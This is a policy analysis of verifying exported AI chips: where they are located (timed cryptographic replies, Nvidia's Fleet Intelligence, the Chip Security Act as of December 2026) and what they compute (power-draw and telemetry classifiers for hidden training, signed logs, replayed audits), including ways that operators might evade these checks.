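Cloud companies objected to the 2024 proposal partly because of its cost. They sell many services online to customers who expect to start within minutes, and the proposal would have required identity checks on foreign customers whether they rented one ordinary server or thousands of AI chips. Requiring checks only above a high threshold would resolve much of this objection. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting 300 Blackwell chips for a year costs almost $8 million. Spending a few thousand dollars to investigate a customer of that size is reasonable, and very few customers are that large.

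A related objection is that foreign customers will move to providers in other countries. Nvidia made a broader version of this argument when it told the Journal that Biden's controls had "ceded ground to foreign rivals". The concern was justified for the 2024 proposal, which put the burden mainly on American cloud companies. It applies less to a rule tied to the chips, because Indosat and Amazon both depend on American hardware. Customers could still move to providers that use Chinese chips, but those chips are often slower.

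Privacy is harder to deal with. Identity documents and payment details are valuable to thieves, and a foreign customer may not want the US government to know what it rents. European law also limits companies' ability to collect personal data and send it abroad. Even without names, a competitor could work out from usage totals when an AI company is training a new model.

Auditors can add up a customer's chip-hours without seeing its data or model, so these audits are less intrusive than they may sound. The shared platform could also keep the totals secret from other providers and alert BIS only when a customer exceeds the limit. Neither measure would reassure anyone who distrusts BIS itself, which may include companies in countries friendly to the United States. Avellar and Grunewald classify these audits as relatively invasive and would restrict them to large customers in places with a high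 risk of prohibited use.

One argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips is that a cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes if it discovers a military project, whereas BIS cannot retrieve chips from a laboratory in China. The provider also has records that an investigator could examine later. This advantage over selling the chips depends on someone checking the records in time, because closing an account does not recover a finished model that the customer has already downloaded.

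## Verifying where a chip is

Officials can estimate a chip's location remotely by sending it a message over a network and timing the reply. This method, called delay-based location verification, could have confirmed that INF Tech's rented chips were in Jakarta, but not what the company was computing on them. Researchers have tried a simple version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia now has its own location software. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill meant to reveal when American AI chips sold abroad end up in China.

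### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. Delay-based verification instead uses the data center's network connection and a security feature that advanced chips already have.

Each of these chips contains a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has. The chip can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip produced the signature. This is attestation, the same proof of identity that an inspector can use to tell a real server from a replica. The location check adds a clock:

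1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The signature travels back to the server, which stops the clock.
4. The server uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed the right number.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

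Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. A computer next to the landmark server can't sign the number in the chip's place either, because it doesn't have the key. It could only forward the number to the chip and wait for the signature, which would take at least as long as contacting the chip directly.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to cover the distance twice:

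greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the signature arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and the network equipment and the signing also take time. Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a smuggler can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia by slowing down the connection.

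How fast a reply must be to rule out China depends on where the server is. This table gives approximate straight-line distances to the nearest part of mainland China or the Chinese island of Hainan.

| Landmark server in | Distance to China | Reply needed within |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jakarta | 2,700 km | 27 milliseconds |
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8 milliseconds |
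| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 milliseconds |
| Central Hong Kong | 30 km | 0.3 milliseconds |

The test should be easy to pass in most of Southeast Asia. A data center in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore, must answer a server there within 20 milliseconds and should normally need only a few. The test is much harder to pass in Taiwan, where Flying Tiger claimed to have installed its 130 servers, because ordinary network delays could use up the 1.7 milliseconds allowed even if the chips had never left the island. It is close to useless in Hong Kong, which is a short drive from Shenzhen, so it could do little to confirm that the licensed H200s stayed in the city, as they reportedly had to.

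Using several servers can narrow down the area. If a chip is within 400 km of a server in Singapore and within 200 km of one in Kuala Lumpur, it must be where the two circles overlap. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data center in Johor from its neighbor.

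### Chips that don't answer

A chip can reply only when it is running and connected, so the method can't follow it through shipping and storage. This is a serious gap because smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to investigations that Transformer cites. A buyer in China would also have a strong reason to keep smuggled chips from contacting a landmark server. Officials would therefore rarely see a chip report from Shenzhen, and would instead find that a chip expected to report from Malaysia never did.

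To notice that, they need a list of the chips that should be responding and a deadline for new ones to come online. With a 60-day deadline, the roughly 1,900 servers that allegedly went from Company-1 to China in the spring of 2025 would all have been overdue by mid-July, before Super Micro's auditors visited the warehouse that August. Company-1 could have claimed that the servers were still in their boxes, but it would have had to explain this to BIS while buying more.

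Chips can also fail to reply for innocent reasons. They break, data centers open late, and some laboratories keep their computers off the internet for security. A missing reply is a reason to send an inspector or ask for the chip back, but it doesn't prove smuggling. BIS would spend its small budget investigating broken chips if it set the deadline too short, but allowing a year would give a smuggler time to close one shell company and open another.

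Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. Checking the purpose would require other hardware that reports on the chip's computation.

### Ways to deceive the server

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly but describe several ways to evade it. They argue that a check can still be worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive.

The method works only if the chip's key stays secret. If someone copied the key, another machine in Malaysia could reply while the real chip worked in China. Avellar and Grunewald would store the keys in a protected component that is minimally connected to the rest of the chip. Since every chip has its own key, a thief who extracted one could impersonate only one chip. To hide a diversion on the scale of Company-1's, the thief would have to repeat this thousands of times, unless a design flaw exposed the keys of every chip of a given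 model at once.

The landmark servers need protection too, because anyone who controls one can make it report false times. A larger network helps, since a corrupted server's results should conflict with those from nearby servers.

The conversion from time to distance is another weak point. An operator can locate a chip more precisely by measuring how long signals usually take between known points and subtracting the typical delays. This assumes that the chip's connection is typical. Signals over an unusually direct private line could arrive sooner than the operator expects, which would make the chip seem closer than it is.

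No connection can be faster than light in a vacuum, which travels about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious official could use that speed instead of the one for fiber, and subtract nothing for other delays. A reply within 4 milliseconds would then put the chip within 600 km of the server, which still rules out China if the server is in Singapore. This limit is rough, but nobody can beat it, which makes it more useful for export controls than a precise estimate that somebody might manipulate.

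Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many servers near countries with a high risk of diversion, so that chips that are where their owners say they are can reply quickly. Their proposed chip registry would also tie each chip to a particular site. An owner can obscure a chip's location by slowing its replies, but if the registry lists the chip in Johor, replies too slow to confirm that location are a warning sign.

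### The H100 prototype and the cost

The prototype on H100 chips used Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer, so a working system might not need its own network of machines. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. It is good evidence that existing chips can take part in the timing, but weak evidence about how well a global system would resist a government trying to deceive it.

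Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimate that developing the firmware (the basic software built into the chip) would cost less than $1 million. They think the network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data center business took in roughly the higher amount every 15 minutes last quarter. The estimate leaves out the staff BIS would need to follow up on silent chips, who could easily cost more than the network.

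Estimates of the time required vary more. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. But James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. If he is right, a firmware update might be enough. One estimate from Grunewald's institute is that this could take as little as six months.

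Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly already uses something similar to track its own AI chips and protect them from theft. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* attributes this to two sources who spoke to Reuters. The precedent is encouraging, but Alphabet has an easier task because it runs the data centers itself, whereas BIS would be checking on owners who may be trying to deceive it.

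### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers could use to monitor their chips across several data centers. It estimates a chip's location partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with servers that Nvidia runs. Avellar and Grunewald report that the location feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

A voluntary tool does little against smuggling because smugglers can choose not to use it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool is free. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The announcement came one day before two House committees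 questioned Jensen Huang about diversion.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips by then, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). At the price Indosat paid, 100,000 chips would be worth about $4.3 billion, or only 4 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in a single quarter.

The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, which rented out chips in Southeast Asia. As announced, it apparently would not cover Hao Global, which claimed to be buying for an American customer, or Flying Tiger, which sold servers. A smuggler could avoid it by not claiming to be a cloud company, unless Nvidia extended it to all foreign buyers.

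Nvidia also runs the servers and would be checking its own customers. If it discovered that a large buyer had diverted thousands of chips, it would lose sales and might face questions about what it had known. Nvidia says the US government will be able to use the software in audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Audits would be most useful if BIS received the original timing records, including failed checks, rather than Nvidia's summary of them.

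### The Chip Security Act

In the spring of 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, was planning a bill on tracking chips. Reuters reported that he wanted rules to verify where chips were and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

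The Chip Security Act, introduced that May, focused on location. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored it, and Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, led the House version with Foster and others. Huizenga's bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. License holders would also have had to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

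In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act. The revision gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days, and companies no longer necessarily had to verify location electronically. As Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, inspections became one of the methods Commerce could choose.

Huizenga then offered another version, dated June 28, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. This version starts with a study. The table compares the original bill with Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

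| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparatory study | None before the first requirement | Commerce assesses possible methods and reports to Congress within 210 days |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification by any feasible technique | On-site audits, signed company statements, timed replies to a landmark server, or another method Commerce accepts |
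| Reports of problems | Required from license holders | Commerce may require them when a check can't rule out diversion |
| Methods to study later | Include checking workloads and modifying chips that someone acquired illegally | Mention neither of these |
| Waiver | None | Allowed under certain conditions, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The June version is weaker in most respects. Commerce only has to impose requirements consistent with its own recommendations, so it could avoid requiring much tracking by recommending very little. The amendment also allows American companies and their subsidiaries to state periodically that all their chips are accounted for. It calls these statements "attestations", but they are another kind of declaration and involve no cryptography, although the company must show that it continuously controls the chips, from operation to disposal. Relying on such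 statements may be reasonable for a Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi. Commerce could also accept statements from other organizations it considers reliable, but it is unclear whether they would have to show the same control.

The 2025 bill required a license holder to report a problem when it had credible information about one, so someone had to find the problem first. The June amendment would usefully let Commerce require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a country of concern, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. That would cover a chip's failure to respond, which is the evidence a delay-based system is most likely to produce.

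The amendment could still miss two groups of chips. Chips already abroad would need no security mechanism unless someone re-exported or transferred them, and the amendment does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. If Commerce chose inspections rather than firmware, a seller that believed Alan Hao Hsu's story about an American customer would have no reason to arrange an inspection.

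### Its progress by December 2026

By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The two chambers still had to negotiate the final bill. In November the spying allegations against Alice Huang increased support for chip controls. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that three chip measures were under consideration for the defense bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus in Congress for limiting exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

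Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the chip bills on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defense package. One of those two would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

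The Chip Security Act was not yet law on December 5. Its chances looked good because Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century, but negotiators can remove a measure at a late stage. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to keep another chip export bill out of the defense package.

If Congress kept the June deadlines and the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce would owe its report in late July 2027, a proposed rule in late September and a final rule by the end of the year. Commerce could move faster, but if it took the full year, the requirement would come more than two and a half years after Huizenga introduced a bill that gave Commerce 180 days.

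### The case for tracking

Supporters can argue that tracking would make investigators less dependent on tips and luck. A server in Singapore can contact thousands of chips a day, and inspectors can then visit the places where chips did not respond. Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

Honest buyers might also benefit. Both versions of the bill ask Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms. A Malaysian company that could show its chips' location every week would have a good argument for getting its next license faster.

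The industry has found it harder to argue that tracking is impossible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence three months earlier. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, although they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. The association may have meant a mandate covering every exported chip, which is harder to implement than a voluntary product, but it called the requirements "untested" despite the H100 prototype.

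### The case against it

Opponents have a stronger argument that new security features can introduce new flaws. A data center may run banking software or hold medical records, and firmware that accepts outside messages gives attackers another place to look for weaknesses. The timing check doesn't need access to customers' data, so a careful design can keep the risk small. Huizenga's amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, and it instructs Commerce to prioritize reducing security risks in later versions. That instruction is sensible, but the risk would depend on how well Nvidia wrote and tested the firmware.

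Foreign buyers also fear that if a chip reports its location to Americans, Americans could one day turn it off. The fear has some basis, because Foster originally wanted unlicensed chips not to start, and the May 2025 text directed Commerce to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. But measuring a delay doesn't require a kill switch, and none of the three versions of the bill orders one. The June amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

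This only partly addresses the fear. "Does not direct" is weaker than "prohibits", and the amendment leaves Commerce's other export control powers untouched. Congress could also pass a stricter law later. Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to propose one in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting. Cautious foreign buyers would consider that proposal as well as the current bill.

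If enough buyers react this way, tracking could undermine the American influence it is supposed to protect. Huawei could advertise chips that don't report to Washington, although buyers who distrust the American government may also distrust the Chinese one. But Huawei's chips were far behind Nvidia's in quality and supply when Transformer examined the question in 2025, so most buyers would probably accept a location check to get the better product. The June amendment directs Commerce to compare foreign and American chips every year. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, they were inconsistent with national security, and its other powers had not dealt with the competition from foreign chips. It would give Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days before any waiver.

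Chinese authorities reacted to the bill in 2025 by questioning the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded that the chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. China could use a tracking law to justify refusing even licensed H200s, which the June amendment would cover like other advanced chips sold abroad. But it turned away most H200s in 2026 without such a law, so the reaction of buyers in other countries would matter more to Nvidia's sales.

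Industry got much of what it asked for on practical matters. In July 2025 its associations requested a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. The June amendment schedules the assessment after the law passes but before the requirement takes effect, and calls for Commerce to consult chip companies and security experts. It also does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical hardware changes, which largely addresses industry's complaint about two- to three-year design cycles.

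Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, criticizes these concessions as too lenient. She thinks the deadlines are far too long and objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. Her objection to the audits is a good one, because Company-1 allegedly prepared replicas for its visitors. Commerce could fix the problem in its rule by requiring surprise visits, or by using timed replies for most buyers and auditing only chips that fail to respond.

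Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a more basic doubt in 2025. He argued that location checks make sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and he thought it might soon stop wanting to. Trump's approval of H200 sales that December seemed to support him. A year later Congress was about to ban sales of better chips, but the June text leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which had reportedly been rushing H200 licenses a few months earlier.

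## Verifying what a chip is computing

An operator can declare that its chips only run a finished chatbot while secretly training a new model on them. A location check can't reveal this, because the chips are where they should be. In 2026 several researchers tested whether an auditor could detect hidden training from a chip's electricity use and similar measurements. Their detectors could usually distinguish training a model from running one, though some ways of disguising the training worked fairly well. None of the experiments tested whether civilian work could be distinguished from military work.

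Training matters in US export policy because BIS asks cloud companies to promise not to provide access for training models on behalf of companies headquartered in China. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the chip controls rest on the assumption that end use can be verified after a sale, but provide no way to verify it. Most of the researchers had in mind an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor a rival's data centers, rather than export controls.

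### Why training leaves a different trace

A language model processes text in a forward pass, in which the chip multiplies the text, encoded as numbers, by the model's weights. Inference consists only of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it.

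An auditor usually doesn't know how much text a chip has processed, so high energy use alone proves little. The pattern of power draw over time is more informative. In training, power draw drops briefly during the optimizer update, because the chip is mostly moving data to and from memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update is the clearest sign of training.

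Training also uses memory differently from inference. Besides the weights, a chip used for training must store a planned change for each weight and, with the most common optimizers, two running averages of past changes. Inference needs the weights and a temporary record of each conversation. But an inference server may fill its memory with many users' conversations, so a full memory is weak evidence of training. Rahman and Tajdari's detector instead measures how quickly memory use levels off and whether it rises and falls with power use.

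During inference, reading a user's prompt keeps the chip's processors busy, much as training does, while memory speed limits how fast the chip can write the answer. A detector built mostly from measurements of chips writing answers may therefore mistake prompt reading for training.

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference for many separate users normally has no shared rhythm.

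### Reading the chip's own counters

Nvidia chips report readings such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, inference for 352, and other work, such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining, for 185. Rahman and Tajdari used the recordings to build a classifier that labels new recordings as "training" or "not training", and it was right 98.2 percent of the time.

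That average includes many easy cases. The classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised runs when it had been trained on examples from the same chip model. Rahman and Tajdari also made 421 training runs in which they disguised the work. Over five rounds, they designed disguises, retrained the classifier on them and tried again. To simulate unfamiliar disguises, they tested the classifier on kinds they had left out of its training examples.

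The classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of the hardest disguised runs, which were designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used that disguise. An auditor would therefore want to keep the classifier secret and update it often, since an evader would need only one disguise that the auditor hadn't seen.

The classifier did better on training spread over several chips, recognizing at least 99.6 percent of those runs even when they were disguised in a way it had not seen. This is reassuring for the largest models, which need thousands of chips, but less so for a small military model that a few chips could train.

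### A probe on the power cable

The owner of a chip controls the software that reads its counters, and so could report false numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore took their measurements from outside the chip, with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, the model that BIS has licensed for China. They recorded the current in five-second pieces at ten million readings per second. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. A classifier sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

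Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. When a disguise was left out of the classifier's own training data, the classifier still caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the language model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent, but they wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weaker evidence about new disguises.

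The disguises reduce training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run that would normally take 30 days would take 42 to 98. That delay would hurt a company racing to release a better model than its competitors, but a weapons laboratory with no deadline might accept it.

All of these recordings came from a single chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two published versions of the classifier to new recordings from an H200. The version trained on recordings of disguised training misclassified every recording of prompt reading as training. The other version made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Kimpson took fewer readings per second and processed them differently, which may partly explain the errors. Even so, an auditor probably couldn't build one classifier in a laboratory and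 trust it at every data center.

### Metering a whole data center

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether one meter on a building's power supply could detect training instead. They had no measurements from a real data center, so they simulated the power draw. Their detector looks for the rhythm of a large training run and can track that rhythm as it speeds up or slows down.

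The detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a hidden run. The meter needs only two readings per second. One of eight disguises evaded the detector in a large share of recordings, up to 73 percent in its strongest form. Because training runs last much longer than five minutes, the detector can add up evidence over time. Over a simulated day, it caught 87 percent of runs using this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run.

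The effective disguise made the model learn less from the same amount of computation, though it did not slow the chips down. In a small experiment on a real chip, the model needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same quality, depending on the version of the disguise.

The detection rates depend on how accurate the simulation is. Its training half is based on published measurements of power draw. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not compared it with a real facility, so the false-alarm rate is particularly uncertain. The method also identifies training by a rhythm in its power draw, and some ordinary programs have a similar rhythm. Data centers may install batteries to protect the grid from these power swings, and a battery could hide the rhythm from a meter placed between it and the grid. The study makes a good case for testing such a meter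 in a real data center, which its authors plan to do.

### How many alarms would be correct

If hidden training is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when it is right 98 percent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized 98.9 percent of training runs and raised false alarms on 3.06 percent of the others. Suppose a cloud company's customers declare 10,000 sessions as inference, but 100 of them are really training. The classifier would flag about 99 of those 100, along with about 303 of the 9,900 real inference sessions. Only about one in four of its 402 alarms would be correct.

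In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are really training, *r* is the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are correct = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows:

| Sessions really training | Correct alarms per 10,000 sessions | False alarms per 10,000 sessions | Share of alarms that are correct |
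| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Disguising training lowers the share of alarms that are correct. If 1 session in 100 is disguised training and the classifier detects only 43 percent of those sessions, about one alarm in eight is correct.

A cloud company could tolerate having only one in four alarms be correct, because it could ask all 402 flagged customers what they were doing or look more closely at their accounts. BIS couldn't send inspectors to all 402, and it would have trouble justifying a penalty based on an alarm that is probably false.

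The auditor can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before raising one, but will then miss more training. Watching for longer also helps. If 1 run in 100 were secretly training under the best disguise, the data center study's rates for a full day imply that about nine alarms in ten would be correct. This estimate is at least as uncertain as the simulation behind it. Repeated measurements help less when the same honestly declared program triggers the same false alarm every time.

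### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson's own experiment tested whether a chip was doing anything other than its declared work, which is closer to what a verifier of an end-use declaration needs to know. Kimpson recorded the current on one H200 while the chip read prompts, wrote answers and sat idle. A program learned the patterns in these recordings and flagged anything different, without needing examples of training or of disguises.

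The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second recordings of hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The chip spent less than half an hour writing answers. The program raised no false alarms in that time, but the period was too short to rule out a rate as high as about six an hour during such work.

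The reference recordings are the weak point. If the auditor forgets to record one kind of declared work, the program usually raises constant alarms and the auditor notices the mistake. If the owner secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording, the program can learn to classify training as normal, and it then raises no alarm for hidden training.

An auditor would therefore have to supervise the recording, repeat it on several days and occasionally test the program on known training. Kimpson found that this test can give false reassurance, because the program may still detect obvious training after it has stopped detecting well-hidden training. The work would also grow with the number of models declared. Kimpson used one small model, whereas a cloud company may run hundreds and replace them every few months.

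An alarm from this program means that the workload is undeclared, and it may or may not be training. An owner who switched to a new chatbot without telling anyone would also set it off. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation.

### Who has to be trusted

Each kind of measurement relies on somebody's honesty or on a device that nobody has tampered with.

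| Measurement | Who controls it | What the auditor has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counters, when a cloud company checks a customer | The cloud company | Its own software |
| Chip counters, when an outsider checks the owner | The owner | Security features that stop the owner from changing the readings |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | The auditor | That nobody has moved or bypassed the probe |
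| Meter on a building's power supply | The auditor | That no equipment behind the meter hides the pattern |
| Comparison with recorded work | The auditor, with the owner's help | That the chip did only the declared work during the recording |

The first row suits a cloud company that honestly wants to know what its customers do. Ansari considered workload classification ready for use in this case, but not yet against people who try to defeat it.

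If the cloud company is under suspicion, as Megaspeed is, its counters are of little use unless the chip protects them. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements. The owner must not be able to alter the readings inside the chip, the chip must sign the readings with its secret key, as in a location check, and nobody must be able to replace the program that analyzes the readings.

An auditor who uses a probe doesn't have to trust the chip as much but needs more access to the building, because somebody has to install the probe, seal it and probably visit it regularly. An American auditor would probably get that access more easily in Abu Dhabi than in China.

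*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers the worst case, in which the auditor trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it. The auditor can send the chip small puzzles and time the answers, because a chip that is busy with something else should answer more slowly. The delay may show that a chip is busy, but it gives little detail about what it is computing.

### How much work a power meter can miss

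Instead of asking what kind of work a chip is doing, an auditor could ask whether it has used more electricity than the declared work needs. The difficulty is that the same number of operations can take very different amounts of energy, depending on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work could hide in this uncertainty:

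largest hidden computation = energy that the declared work might or might not have used ÷ lowest energy needed per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work could take anywhere from 60 to 100 kilowatt-hours. An owner who does it with 60 can use another 40 for undeclared work, and a meter reading of 100 will look normal.

On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs faster. It is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a way of running the chip that hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity.

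Much of the uncertainty disappears if the auditor reruns the declared work and measures its energy use. With this and several other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059. In a data center with 10,000 chips, that would still allow as much hidden computation as 590 chips can do at full speed. This limit would seriously constrain anyone trying to secretly train a leading model, but not a military project that needs 100 chips.

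### Signed workload records

An auditor could learn much more from a record of the work itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal in which the chip logs what it does and provides cryptographic evidence that the log is genuine. The log could identify the model, the program and the data, so the auditor wouldn't have to guess from the power draw. Many chips already have some of the necessary security features, but making them strong enough to resist a government is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Owners might also have to replace older chips.

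In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the record outside the chips. Devices on every cable into and out of the data center would calculate a hash of all traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. The auditor would keep only the hashes and later pick some at random. The operator would then have to produce the matching data and show, in a secure facility, that the declared model turns those inputs into those outputs.

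The auditor can use the same formula as for counting servers to choose the number of checks. If the operator has misreported 0.1 percent of the traffic, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

This proposal would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, because the outgoing data would not match any declared work. It wouldn't stop an operator from training the model inside, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying it out on a disk. Nobody has built the design yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration in a few months.

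### Re-running samples of the work

A signed record can still be false if the operator wrote it dishonestly in the first place. One test is to repeat part of the work and compare the results. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built a working version for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model a little further. It works as follows:

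1. The company records each training step and regularly saves the complete state of the training.
2. At the end it seals the records with hashes, so that it can't change them later.
3. Only then does the customer's auditor choose which steps to check, partly at random.
4. The auditor loads a saved state from before each chosen step, repeats the training from there and compares the results with the record.

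Xia and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion weights and caught false reports and skipped steps. Repeating a training run often gives slightly different numbers because computers round differently. They avoided this by fixing the order of the calculations and reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

Random checks can easily miss a small violation. If a run has 200 steps and the auditor repeats 10 of them, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5 percent when the run contains one and 41 percent when it contains ten. With ten false steps, the auditor needs about 40 checks for a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. Xia and colleagues instead concentrated checks on steps with unusual readings. This cut the time needed for an equally reliable audit by 49 and 67 percent in two tests, but raised it by 38 percent in a third, where the false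 steps looked normal.

An auditor can also repeat inference. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to do this even though the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question. The auditor uses the same random numbers as the operator and checks whether the declared model would have given the operator's answer. The method can detect small departures from the declared settings, but the experiments left out some techniques that companies commonly use to speed up their models.

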